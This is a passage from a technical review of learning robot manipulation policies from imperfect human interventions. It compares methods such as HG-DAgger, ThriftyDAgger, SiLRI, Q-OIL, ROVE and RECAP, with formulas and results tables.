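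### Corrections that follow another strategy

A correction can work and still harm training. Suppose the base policy picks up a cup from the left, and the supervisor, who is used to picking it up from the right, takes over halfway and switches to that side. Both approaches work, but after cloning, the policy has learned two ways to act in nearly the same state.

If the policy outputs an average, the gripper heads for the middle of the cup. If it samples, the gripper may start towards one side and then switch. If the policy made four independent choices along the way, each with an even chance of left or right, the gripper would stick to one side in only one attempt in eight. Real policies do better, because a first move to the left brings the gripper into states where most of the data also goes left. Many also choose several steps at a time, which leaves fewer chances to switch. The risk is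 greatest near the start of the movement, before the two strategies separate.

A trainer can't find this problem by checking the corrections for mistakes, because they contain none. The supervisor can't easily avoid it either. Teegavarapu and colleagues note that people watching a robot see only what it happens to do, not its whole policy, so they may correct it with a strategy it would never have used. They argue from this that treating corrections as strict targets can leave the policy with an unwanted mixture of strategies. Their evidence is the gap in value between human actions and those of the final policy. They did not run an experiment in which the corrections use one strategy and the base policy uses another, which would show how much the mixture reduces the success rate.

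### Dependence on help

Zhao and colleagues report that intervening at every minor mistake makes training less efficient because the policy becomes "overly reliant on human assistance". The policy trains on the states that the mixed policy reaches, and many of those are states that the supervisor has just corrected.

In reinforcement learning, the supervisor's success can also make the learner's mistakes look harmless. Suppose the learner jams the peg, and the supervisor always frees it and finishes ten steps later. With $\gamma = 0.97$, the jammed state has a value of $0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$ under the supervisor's policy, but zero under the learner's policy if the learner can never free the peg itself. HIL-SERL's update is meant to estimate the value under the learner's policy, since it uses an action drawn from that policy in the next state. But if the record contains only human actions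 in jammed states, the network has to extrapolate to the learner's action, and its estimate may be close to 0.74. The action that caused the jam then looks almost as good as one that avoided it.

Ankile and colleagues measured what early help did to HIL-SERL in a simulation where a robot arm puts a square nut on a peg. They tested the policy without help throughout, with these results:

| Help during training | Success alone after 130,000 steps | Success alone after 300,000 steps |
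|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 90% |
| Operator for the first 130,000 steps, then none | 0% | 78% |
| None for the first 150,000 steps, then operator | 26% | 94% |

An operator tried three styles of early help in sessions totalling 12 hours: frequent takeovers, short bursts, and long stretches of control. Across the three sessions, the learner attempted 637 training episodes with no takeover and failed all of them. Help that began after the learner could succeed by itself seemed to speed up training. The learner reached 80 per cent after 210,000 steps instead of 250,000, although the final difference was only about one standard error.

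This is the opposite of the schedule that Luo and colleagues used, which had many interventions at first and fewer later. The evidence comes from one simulated training run per condition. A fault in the hand controller made the gripper open or close by accident at the start of many takeovers, until the researchers fixed it partway through. The fault can't be the whole explanation, because the session with long stretches of control came after the repair and also ended at zero.

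On a harder version of the task, where the nut could start almost anywhere, the operator joined after 200,000 steps. Towards the end of training, the operator took over in 85 to 96 per cent of episodes. Success with help rose to 95 per cent, but the policy succeeded only 2 per cent of the time on its own. The help did not cause this failure, since a learner without an operator did no better over a million steps. But a trainer who looked only at the success rate during training would have thought the robot had nearly mastered the task.

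### Skilled and unskilled supervisors

Zhao and colleagues made the most direct comparison of human supervisors. Their method, SiLRI, combines imitation with reinforcement learning and relies less on imitation where human actions are inconsistent. On the block-pushing task, a skilled operator and an unskilled one each supervised one training run with each method. The skilled operator took 99 steps per successful episode, and the unskilled one took 125.

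After an hour, HG-DAgger averaged 63 per cent over the two runs, with a lower confidence bound of 40 per cent. SiLRI averaged about 74 per cent over the last ten minutes and varied less. The result fits the idea that a policy that only clones its supervisor depends more on that supervisor. But the comparison used one operator of each kind, and the two may have differed in ways other than skill. A confidence interval from two runs also describes little more than how far apart they were.

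Slowness alone could explain some of the difference. The robot's attempts at this task end after 120 steps, so a clone that moved at the unskilled operator's average pace would often run out of time.

In the same study, HG-DAgger outperformed every other method in the first ten minutes of training, but its performance then declined on several tasks. On the knot-hanging task, where even people struggle with the hook, its success rate dropped to 40 per cent as more poor corrections came in, while SiLRI reached a steady 100 per cent after an hour. These percentages are averages over ten episodes. The five-choice example predicts this early lead and later decline for a learner that starts out worse than its supervisor and then catches up.

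HG-DAgger still did much better on the knot than HIL-SERL and ConRFT. In a separate test of 15 trials, the policy it learned from imperfect corrections succeeded in 53 per cent, while the policies from the other two never succeeded. Neither of those methods had found a way to do the task within the hour.

Simulated supervisors allow a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can change their skill without changing anything else. Teegavarapu and colleagues used policies from different stages of training to supply the corrections on three manipulation tasks. When they did the tasks themselves, the weakest supervisors succeeded 42 to 58 per cent of the time, the second tier 60 to 80 per cent, the third 68 to 94 per cent, and the best 100 per cent.

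With perfect supervisors, most learning methods did well, and HG-DAgger was competitive. Every method lost some performance as the supervisors got worse, including the proposed method, Q-OIL, which treats corrections as hints about what to explore. Q-OIL's lead over the others was largest with the weakest supervisors. However, a half-trained policy used as a supervisor may not make the same mistakes as a clumsy person, and it probably doesn't reproduce the first seconds of a takeover, when a person is getting their hands into position.

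### When cloning imperfect people works

Ordinary operators do not always ruin a clone. Ai and colleagues had three people with different amounts of experience in remote control supervise a robot arm that hangs mugs on a rack. Each person completed three rounds of 25 episodes, with HG-DAgger training after each round. The share of time under human control, counted from the start of the experiment, fell for all three:

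| Operator | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| Second | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| Third | 16.4% | 14.7% |

These are running totals, so they understate the change. If the rounds were about equally long, the second operator was in control for roughly 13 per cent of the time in rounds two and three, down from 35 per cent in the first. By the end, 40 to 55 per cent of each person's episodes had needed no takeover.

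A falling share of interventions does not prove that the policy improved, because an operator who becomes more patient or less attentive also intervenes less. But in the wider study, HG-DAgger policies succeeded without help in at least 90 per cent of trials on each of the eight tasks, including mug hanging. A hundred trajectories with corrections raised average success from 26 to 94 per cent, while a hundred extra demonstrations raised it to 58 per cent.

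The weak base policies may be part of the reason. They succeeded in 4 to 53 per cent of trials, so a supervisor could be far from perfect and still outperform them. The equipment probably helped too. The operators held motorised control arms that followed the robot's movements until takeover, so their hands were already in the right position when they began each correction. The humanoid's operators had to find that position themselves.

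## Getting better interventions before training on them

A trainer can prevent some of this damage before choosing a learning rule. Written instructions can help supervisors step in at better times, and software can take over part of their job. If a supervisor's errors are predictable, the trainer can correct the recorded actions afterwards.

### Written instructions

Zhao and colleagues wrote a procedure to keep their operators from stepping in at every minor mistake. It has four rules:

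1. In the first three to five episodes, take control from the start and complete the task.
2. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, leave it alone until the episode times out.
3. If it goes badly off course twice in the same place, step in earlier in the next episode, at the point where the deviation first began.
4. If the robot fails five episodes in a row, perform the whole task in the next one.

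Suppose the arm drifts left of the hole in episode 8 and again in episode 11. The operator lets both episodes time out, then takes over in episode 12 as soon as the drift starts.

The first rule keeps early help short, unlike the long sessions in Ankile and colleagues' simulation that left the learner unable to succeed alone. The second rule lets a reinforcement learner learn where drifting left leads, which two rescues would have hidden. The third rule puts the correction where the mistake begins.

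The rules suit HG-DAgger less well, because an episode without a takeover adds nothing to its training data. Waiting also requires a robot that can fail safely. While their robot learned to close a bin, Zhao and colleagues used software to keep its gripper inside a box about 20 centimetres across. They concede that operators can't follow the procedure strictly in practice. They also used the procedure with every method they compared, so their experiments don't show how much it helped.

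Instructions can also cover how long a takeover should last. Many recent policies choose a block of several actions at a time, and *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) discards any intervention shorter than one block because such a policy can't learn from it. An operator who knows the block length can keep control for at least that long.

### When the learner asks for help

With human gating, the supervisor watches the robot constantly and decides when to take over. Learner gating lets the supervisor do something else while software monitors the robot and requests a takeover. Most people in the tunnel study, including novices, preferred a robot that requests takeovers.

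Each request has a cost, because the supervisor has to drop what they are doing, get to the controls and work out what is going on. For LazyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues express the supervisor's burden as

$$B = L\,C + D$$

where $C$ is the number of times control changes hands in an episode, $L$ is the time each switch takes and $D$ is the number of steps under human control. Ten takeovers of two steps each cost $20L + 20$, while two takeovers of ten steps each cost $4L + 20$. If a switch takes as long as 30 steps, that is 620 against 140.

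LazyDAgger therefore aims for fewer, longer takeovers. Its predecessor, SafeDAgger, uses the same threshold for handing over control and for taking it back, so control flips back and forth when the predicted difference between the two actions hovers around that threshold. LazyDAgger prevents this by using a lower threshold for returning control, just as a thermostat turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20.

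In simulations of three walking and running robots, with a program as the supervisor, LazyDAgger needed 60 per cent fewer switches than SafeDAgger. But longer takeovers can mean more steps under human control, as they did in a simulated cloth-smoothing task. Setting the two burdens equal gives the switching time above which LazyDAgger saves effort:

$$L^* = \frac{D_{\text{Lazy}} - D_{\text{Safe}}}{C_{\text{Safe}} - C_{\text{Lazy}}}$$

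If it cuts the switches from 20 to 8 but raises the human's steps from 100 to 160, it saves time overall when each switch takes longer than five steps.

Longer takeovers may also give cleaner data. If each takeover begins with ten hesitant steps, those steps make up half of a 20-step takeover but only a tenth of a 100-step one. But Wang and Kantor point out that long stretches of expert control can carry the robot far from the states its own policy reaches.

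A large difference between two actions doesn't always matter. The gripper can take many routes through empty space, but a few millimetres matter at the hole. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, replaced the difference with measures of novelty and risk. Novelty is the disagreement among several policies, much like the doubt that HG-DAgger logs, and the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

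$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

Here $\hat{Q}$ estimates the discounted probability of success under the robot's own policy. The trainer sets a budget, such as 1 per cent, and the robot asks for help in states that would rank in the top 1 per cent for novelty or risk among those it has visited.

The researchers tested this on a simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder. Each interactive method had 10,000 steps of training, and the last column covers successful training episodes:

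| Method | Who starts a takeover | Success alone | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Learner | 24% | 18% |
| LazyDAgger | Learner | 48% | 11% |
| HG-DAgger | Human | 57% | 17% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Learner | 73% | 42% |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, but it collected more than twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger, so the comparison doesn't show that its requests for help came at better moments than the human's interventions. On a real robot that routed a cable around pegs, the two methods used similar amounts of human control, and ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials, compared with 10 for HG-DAgger.

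The case for learner gating is stronger when one person supervises several robots. In one study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots at once. With ThriftyDAgger, participants played a card-matching game between requests, and the robots averaged 9.2 completed tasks per session. With HG-DAgger, participants watched all three robots and had no game, but the robots averaged only 5.1. ThriftyDAgger also needed slightly fewer human actions in this study (179 against 198).

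Learner gating has its own weaknesses. LazyDAgger assumes that the robot can pause while it waits for the supervisor, which a car on a motorway cannot do. The learner can also fail to notice danger. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a case in a driving simulator where the car in front suddenly turned. A human would have stepped in, but the disagreement among the policies stayed too low to trigger a request.

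Their own method, AIM, trains the gate to imitate the supervisor's decisions. After one or two episodes of human gating, a network learns to output $-1$ for the supervisor's actions and $+1$ for the learner's actions wherever the two differ by more than a threshold. Training also propagates high scores back to earlier steps, so that the gate can request help before the learner makes the mistake. With 2,000 steps of supervisor attention, AIM's policy succeeded in 82 per cent of drives, compared with 58 per cent for ThriftyDAgger and 61 per cent for HG-DAgger. HG-DAgger's budget also had to cover the time the supervisor spent watching.

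However, the supervisor was a program that intervened whenever the two actions differed by more than a threshold, which is the same rule AIM's gate is built to learn. The people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study responded to a lack of progress instead, so AIM's gate might predict people's interventions less accurately.

### Software that does the intervening

Learner gating still leaves the correction to a person. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, automate much of that too. Their system estimates a value $V$ that should rise from 0 at the start of an attempt to 1 at success, and steps in when it stops rising. With $\Delta V$ for the change in value over one step, the risk score is

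$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^{\,i}\,\bigl(0.005 - \Delta V_{t-i}\bigr)$$

An attempt that succeeds in 100 steps gains about 0.01 per step, twice the expected minimum of 0.005. At $V = 0.4$, the score is about $-0.017$ after eight steps at that pace, $+0.017$ after eight steps without progress, and $+0.051$ after eight steps that each lose 0.01. The score therefore rises when progress stalls, and people also seem to respond to stalling.

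Once the system steps in, it searches a memory of past episodes for a similar stuck state and retrieves a better state that the robot reached later in the same episode. A second policy, trained by behaviour cloning on such recoveries, steers the robot towards that state. A person can still take over if this fails.

UniIntervene reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent when it was added to HIL-SERL on five real tasks. Success rose from 81 to 88 per cent, but with 20 test episodes per task, this is only seven more successes in 100 trials.

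*UniIntervene++*, from October 2026, reduces the human share much further. Its scheduler chooses among three controllers: the learner's policy, a controller that steers back to a demonstrated path, and CodePolicy, a program of task-specific movements that uses the estimated positions of objects. The scheduler learns from rewards which controller works best in each situation, and receives a small penalty whenever it chooses a controller other than the learner's policy.

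To keep the learner from depending on help, the system regularly runs a probe, in which the learner acts alone for a while. The learner passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it, or if it completes the task. The system lengthens the next probes after several passes in a row and shortens them when the learner strays too far. On a ring-transfer task, the learner's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent during training, and its success rate without help rose from zero to 88 per cent.

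Across five tasks, the average results were:

| Method | Success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

UniIntervene++'s 0.77 per cent amounts to 28 seconds of human control per hour of robot time, compared with 32 minutes for HIL-SERL. But humans or software were intervening in 56 per cent of UniIntervene++'s steps, so its learner got about as much help as HIL-SERL's. Much of the human work has moved from steering the robot to preparing CodePolicy for each task. Success fell to zero on both tasks tested without CodePolicy. The 28 seconds also exclude the time a person spends standing by in case something goes wrong.

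### Errors that the software inherits

Automated supervisors can inherit human errors through their training data. UniIntervene's value function learns from labels that rise steadily through every successful episode. If a supervisor pauses or takes a detour before succeeding, those steps still get rising labels, as if they were progress, so the system may not recognise similar behaviour as stalling. Every step of a failed episode gets a label of zero, even if the robot did everything right until it dropped the object at the end.

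The recovery policy can also copy clumsy movements. The memory stores only segments in which the estimated value rises quickly, which should exclude many slow recoveries. But the same value function determines when interventions happen, so an error in it can affect both their timing and which recoveries are stored.

Deng and colleagues warn that recovery may be unreliable for failures the memory doesn't cover. For example, if earlier supervisors always took over before the peg jammed, the memory contains no jams. The researchers found close matches when they searched the memory from states in their training episodes, but this is little evidence that the memory covers new kinds of failure.

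With AIM, errors in the supervisor's actions can lead to requests for help at the wrong times. Suppose the supervisor always brings the peg down three millimetres left of the hole. The gate is trained to treat this as correct, so it may trigger a request for help when the learner aims at the hole itself. Cai and colleagues explicitly assume that the expert behaves correctly.

UniIntervene++ avoids copying human timing because its scheduler learns from rewards, but its helpers still depend on what a person demonstrated or programmed. This dependence can cause failures, as it did in AutoSERL, an earlier system that relies on a single demonstration. In one ring-transfer attempt, the gripper closed without catching the ring. AutoSERL steered the arm back to the demonstrated path, and the robot carried on without it.

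### Correcting the recorded actions

If a person's errors are consistent, a trainer can estimate them and remove them from the data. Suppose a supervisor always turns a steering wheel 1.5 times as far as needed and half a second late. The right steering angle at any moment is then the angle recorded half a second later, divided by 1.5.

In 2022, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, in *MIND MELD*, used a neural network to learn corrections of this sort for each person. They showed people recordings of a simulated car and asked them to steer as they thought it should go. A path planner and a controller supplied the right steering angle at every moment. The network reads the person's steering shortly before and after time $t$, together with a short list of numbers $w$ that describes the person's habits. It predicts the difference $\hat d_t$ between the right action and the recorded one, and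 the corrected label is

$$\hat a_t = a_t + \hat d_t$$

Seventy-six people supplied the network's training data. For a new person, the system starts from the average $w$ and adjusts only $w$ until the predicted corrections fit that person's calibration drives. The training objective also favors values of $w$ that can be recovered from a person's steering and the predicted corrections, so that $w$ captures individual habits. The learned values correlated with how far people over- or under-corrected and how early or late they reacted.

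Another 42 people then taught the car to reach a goal on a new course. The corrections had improved their labels by 37.6 per cent on the calibration drives. The car reached the goal 2.1 times as often as with ordinary DAgger, and this advantage tended to be greater for people who reacted late.

The participants labelled the car's actions without controlling it, so the corrections might help less with HG-DAgger, which the study did not test. They were also mostly students and used only a steering wheel, while a robot arm allows many more kinds of error.

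The method needs calibration tasks that are similar to the real task and have known right answers. It also assumes that people's habits stay the same across tasks, and it can't predict one-off slips. If a task has two good solutions and the planner accounts for only one, the network may change the other as if it were a mistake.

In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey do not use calibration. They assume that each recorded action is the intended action plus an error, and that all the teachers are trying to teach the same task. Their method, Counter-BC, considers all actions within a radius $\Delta$ of each recorded one and looks for a policy that chooses among them as consistently as possible.

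The supervisor who moved the peg sideways near the hole made movements of 3, −2, 4 and −1 millimetres. With $\Delta = 3$, a movement of 1 millimetre is within 3 millimetres of all four, so the method can treat them as four attempts at the same movement. With $\Delta = 1$, no single movement is close enough to all four, and the policy has to keep a left and a right version. If the peg really was on different sides of the hole, the smaller radius is right, because the larger one could erase a real difference. Sagheb and Losey recommend a larger radius for inexperienced teachers and a smaller one for experts.

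When trained on data from 20 human demonstrators, Counter-BC learned better policies than existing methods did. But like the measures of consistency, it can't detect an error that everyone makes in the same direction. MIND MELD could catch such an error during calibration, when the right answers are known.

### A procedure for a team with mixed operators

No study has tested all these measures together, but a team whose operators differ in skill could combine them as follows:

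1. **Calibrate.** Give everyone the same controls, the same recorded attempts to judge and the same stuck positions to correct. If a planner can supply the right actions, use them to estimate each person's habits.
2. **Instruct.** Adapt the rules to the learning method, agree on one strategy, such as which side of a cup to grasp, and set a minimum length for takeovers.
3. **Assign.** Someone who spots trouble early but steers badly can call a colleague to make the correction. Someone who steers well but misses failures can work with a robot that asks for help, as can anyone who supervises several robots. Record the operator's name with every correction, so that the trainer can later correct or remove one person's data.
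4. **Recheck.** After each round of training, test the policy without help and repeat a few calibration trials. Operators may have changed their habits, and the policy may have overtaken some of them. Stop cloning an operator's corrections once they are no better than what the robot would have done.

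## Learning from corrections without copying their errors

When a trainer stops cloning an operator, training loses that operator's good corrections as well as the bad ones. A less drastic option is a learning rule that keeps all the corrections without assuming they are right. Recent methods differ in how much weight they give a correction and in what information they need to reduce that weight.

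### Imitating people where they are consistent

SiLRI, the method by Zhao and colleagues, gives corrections more weight in states where people act alike. In the knot-hanging task, it imitates people closely while picking up the knot and loosely near the hook.

SiLRI fits a model of the human to the demonstrations and corrections by behaviour cloning. For each state $s$, the model gives a mean action $\mu_\beta(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_\beta(s)$. The policy maximises reward, but its own mean action $\mu_\pi(s)$ has to stay within a multiple $\kappa$ of that standard deviation:

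$$\|\mu_\pi(s)-\mu_\beta(s)\| \le \kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s)\quad\text{for every } s$$

The program updates the human model only after 50 new human steps. If it trained more often on the same few recordings, the standard deviation could shrink close to zero, which would make people look more consistent than they are.

To enforce the limit, SiLRI puts a price on breaking it. This price is called a Lagrange multiplier, and SiLRI trains a network to output a separate one, $\lambda(s)\ge 0$, for each state. The policy then minimises

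$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda(s)}\Bigl[-Q(s,\mu_\pi(s))+\lambda(s)\,\|\mu_\pi(s)-\mu_\beta(s)\|^2\Bigr]$$

The $Q$ term favours actions with high estimated value, much as in HIL-SERL, and the squared distance term favours actions near the human's mean action. Imitation has 60 per cent of the weight at $\lambda=1.5$ and 23 per cent at $\lambda=0.3$.

The multiplier network minimises a loss of its own:

$$-\lambda(s)\Bigl(\|\mu_\pi(s)-\mu_\beta(s)\|^2-\kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s)-0.1\Bigr)$$

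This raises $\lambda$ where the policy is outside the limit and lowers it where the policy is inside. Because $\lambda$ could grow without bound, its network learns at a hundredth of the speed of the other networks. When the robot learned to open a cabinet, the average $\lambda$ soon rose above 1 and later settled around 0.3, so imitation dominated early and reward later.

The limit in this loss differs from the one in the original constraint because it compares a squared distance with a standard deviation and adds some slack. Zhao and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 6, the number of action dimensions, and $\sigma_\beta$ to the average standard deviation, so $\kappa\,\sigma_\beta$ is the sum of the six standard deviations. Actions run from −1 to 1 in each dimension. If every standard deviation is 0.05, the policy can be $\sqrt{0.3+0.1}\approx 0.63$ away from the human mean. If every one is 0.2,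 four times as large, the policy can be $\sqrt{1.2+0.1}\approx 1.14$ away, which is less than twice as far.

The limit works well when the corrections follow two strategies. Suppose half the corrections approach a cup with a sideways action of −0.8 and half with 0.8, and the other five dimensions each have a standard deviation of 0.05. The mean sideways action is 0, which would lead to the middle of the cup. But the limit is $\sqrt{0.8+0.25+0.1}\approx 1.07$, so the policy can settle on either side, depending on which has the higher value.

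Consistent errors are more of a problem. If a full-size action moves the gripper 10 millimetres and a supervisor's corrections are always off by 3 millimetres, the error is 0.3. That is within the limit even if the supervisor never varies, so reward can still correct it. But if the supervisor's standard deviation is 0.05 in every dimension, an error of more than about 6 millimetres exceeds the limit, and SiLRI pulls the policy towards the mistake.

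Across the real tasks, SiLRI took at least 50 per cent less time than HIL-SERL to reach a 90 per cent success rate, a difference of 18 minutes. On the cabinet task, SiLRI needed about 15 minutes and HIL-SERL needed about 20 minutes more than that. The same operator supervised every method on a given task, and an episode counted as a success only if it involved no human help.

Zhao and colleagues also tested SiLRI with parts removed, on a bin-closing task. Without the reward term, the policy had some success after ten minutes but did much worse overall. Without imitation, it did about as well as full SiLRI but took 13 minutes longer. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, the robot could close the bin by itself after ten minutes, as quickly as with full SiLRI, but its performance later dropped as more poor corrections came in. A fixed weight keeps pulling the policy towards the human's actions even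 after the policy performs better than the human.

This supports changing the weight during training. It is weaker evidence for giving each state its own weight, because the researchers did not test a single multiplier that changes over time but is the same in all states.

They also disturbed the robot during tests, with 15 trials per condition. When they moved the bin as the gripper approached, HG-DAgger's success fell from 93 to 7 per cent, while SiLRI's fell only from 100 to 93. When they moved the knot, SiLRI's success fell from 100 to 53 per cent, mainly because the gripper didn't close once it was above the knot. SiLRI had learned the gripper command by plain behaviour cloning, which only copies what people do.

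### A small bonus for human steps

Q-OIL, by Teegavarapu and colleagues, adds a bonus $b$ to the reward at every step under human control, without measuring consistency. The bonus makes the learner more likely to try what the supervisor did.

The simulations used $b=0.025$ and a reward of 1 for success. With $\gamma=0.99$, wasting three steps when success is 20 steps away lowers the value by 0.024, so the bonus makes such a correction look about as good as the best action. A correction that wastes ten steps still looks worse, so the learner has little incentive to copy it.

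An action's average bonus also shrinks as the learner repeats it, because the learner earns no bonus for actions it takes on its own. If the record contains an action 20 times from the supervisor and 60 times from the learner, its average bonus is $b/4$. A correction that looks good only because of its bonus therefore becomes less attractive with repetition.

The bonus can also make the mistake before a takeover look good. This can happen in a chain of three states. In the *approach* state, the learner can line up the peg or jam it. If it jams the peg, the supervisor takes over and frees it. Both routes lead to the *aligned* state, where inserting the peg earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $b=0.2$, and suppose the learner has begun to copy the supervisor's way of freeing the peg.

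A *critic* is the network that estimates $Q$. With a single critic, the bonus enters the value of the *jammed* state, and then the value of the action that led there:

| State and action | No bonus | One critic with bonus | Q-OIL's optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned: insert the peg | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jammed: free the peg | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Approach: line up the peg | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
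| Approach: jam the peg | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

With one critic, jamming the peg scores higher than lining it up (0.99 against 0.90) because it leads to a bonus. In this chain, this happens whenever $b > 1-\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold is 0.01, so even a bonus of 0.025 is too large. Real takeovers make the problem worse because every step earns the bonus. Over a 20-step takeover, the discounted bonuses add up to 0.46, nearly half the reward for success.

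Q-OIL avoids this with two critics. The task critic, $Q_{\text{task}}$, uses the same update as HIL-SERL and never sees the bonus. The optimistic critic, $Q_{\text{opt}}$, adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of everything afterwards from the task critic:

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+b\,I+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the human chose the action and 0 otherwise. The policy favours actions with high $Q_{\text{opt}}$, and a small behaviour-cloning term (weight 0.1) also moves it towards the corrections. In the chain, the learner now tends to free a jammed peg but still tends to avoid jamming it.

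Teegavarapu and colleagues saw the same problem in a toy task of crossing a 20-by-20 grid. With one critic, the bonus inflated the values of all the squares the learner had visited, and the learner got stuck, but it reached the goal with two critics. On simulated manipulation tasks, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew.

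The researchers then had four people supervise six methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 training runs. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed the fewest interventions. HIL-SERL and RLIF, which learns from the decision to intervene, did not learn the tasks within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. On three tasks with a real arm, all supervised by one person, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of the other methods, and it required almost 30 per cent less human effort.

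They also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained model that controls two arms. The pretrained model stayed fixed, and a small policy learned to adjust its actions. In bag assembly, the robot had to pick up a bottle, stretch the side pocket of a backpack and put the bottle in. In coffee pouring, it had to pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. The comparison method, BC+RL, is the same as Q-OIL without the bonus:

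| Task | Method | Full task completed | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag assembly (30 tests) | BC+RL | 0% | 25.2% |
| Bag assembly (30 tests) | Q-OIL | 50% | 18.1% |
| Coffee pouring (10 tests) | BC+RL | 30% | 23.8% |
| Coffee pouring (10 tests) | Q-OIL | 70% | 10.7% |

Both methods learned to pick up the bottle, but only Q-OIL learned to get it into the pocket, with fifteen successes against none. That difference is too large to attribute to chance in testing, but chance in training could still matter because each method seems to have been trained only once. The coffee result is weaker, at seven successes against three.

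The bag-assembly run with Q-OIL had 17 takeovers, compared with 36 for BC+RL. If the two runs were equally long, Q-OIL's takeovers lasted about one and a half times as long as BC+RL's on average. The operator may therefore have supervised the two runs differently, which could account for some of the gap.

### Separating hesitation from recovery

Q-OIL gives the same bonus to a supervisor's fumbling at the start of an intervention as to the recovery that follows. This matters most for robots that are hard to take control of, such as the humanoid in *ROVE*, whose operators start by hesitating or pulling back the hand.

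ROVE divides each intervention episode into three stages. During *rollout*, the robot acts alone. During *adaptation*, the operator has control but is still adjusting to the robot's pose. *Recovery* begins when the operator starts to make sustained progress and lasts until the task is done. ROVE deducts 1 point for every step and nothing more for success. It deducts 500 points both when the robot fails alone and when adaptation ends.

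Suppose the robot acts alone for 100 steps, the operator hesitates for 20 and the recovery takes 60. At the start of the recovery, the remaining total is about −60. During the hesitation it is between −560 and −580, because the penalty is still to come. If the penalty came at the start of the takeover instead, the hesitant steps would have totals between −60 and −80, almost as good as the recovery, and the critic would learn to predict imminent success when a hand pulls back from the toaster.

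ROVE's critic estimates the value $V(s)$ of a state. Its target $\hat V_t$ is the total reward over the next 16 steps plus the estimated value of the state reached after them. An ordinary squared error would make the critic learn the average outcome, including all the clumsy attempts. ROVE uses an *expectile loss* instead:

$$\bigl|\tau-\mathbf{1}\{u<0\}\bigr|\,u^2,\qquad u=\hat V_t-V(s_t)$$

With $\tau=0.7$, the expectile loss gives errors a weight of 0.7 when the estimate is too low and 0.3 when it is too high. Suppose half the recorded attempts from some state lead to a total of −50 and half to −500. The average is −275, but the loss is lowest at −185. The critic's estimate is therefore closer than the average to what a good recovery can achieve from that state.

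It also favors the higher value when the difference is due to luck. If the bread catches on the edge of the slot half the time whatever the robot does, −275 is the correct value and −185 is too optimistic.

The critic then scores each block of 16 actions by its *advantage*, which is the reward during the block plus the change in estimated value. ROVE labels the top 30 per cent of blocks as positive and the rest as negative, and the policy learns to predict the actions from the state and the label. At run time, the system steers the policy towards the actions it associates with the positive label. Hesitant movements can stay in the training data because the policy learns to associate them with the negative label.

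Because this critic rates states, not actions, it can also learn from videos of people doing the task with their own hands. The researchers recorded 180 of these videos for each task, half showing failures. On one test recording, a critic trained without these videos assigned too high a value to a half-erased board.

Over three rounds of training, with about 70 to 100 new episodes in each, success rose from 45 to 80 per cent at the whiteboard and from 57 to 87 per cent at the toaster. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered success at the whiteboard from 65 to 50 per cent. Both versions in that comparison used a horizon of 50 steps, while the version that reached 80 per cent used 16, so nobody has measured this effect at the shorter horizon.

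Placing the boundary too early is worse than placing it a little late, which only makes the critic treat a few good steps as hesitation. An early boundary teaches the critic that hesitation leads to success, and the expectile loss can amplify this error because it favours high outcomes. A trainer who isn't sure when the recovery began should choose the later moment.

### Counting every correction as an improvement

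*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that also trains a policy on positive and negative labels. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The label for the robot's own actions depends on the advantage, as in ROVE, but corrections always get a positive label, even if the critic estimates that they left the robot further from completing the task.

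Amin and colleagues call this reasonable on the assumption that "human experts always provide good corrective actions". They also acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee consistent interventions, and that taking over is disruptive. The published version of *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rule but no longer justifies it with that assumption. It presents the positive label as a deliberate choice, similar to DAgger's treatment of expert actions, and calls for more work on how to label interventions.

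RECAP labels every step of a human takeover as an improvement. If its operators resembled the people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, that label would often be wrong, because 30.1 per cent of the takeovers there reduced progress on the task.

RECAP still produced capable robots. They made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption. On the espresso and varied-laundry tasks, training on the robots' experience more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

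But we can't tell from these results whether positive labels are a good idea, because nobody compared them with labels from the critic. Some of the gains came without any corrections. Two rounds of unsupervised practice raised the rate of successful T-shirt folding by 50 per cent. In another experiment, the robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing the wrong way, and two rounds of practice alone brought its success rate to 97 per cent.

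Training for box assembly did use corrections, with 360 supervised attempts and 600 unsupervised ones in each round. The operators steered two arms with simple grippers, which is easier than matching a humanoid's pose, so their takeovers probably contained less hesitation.

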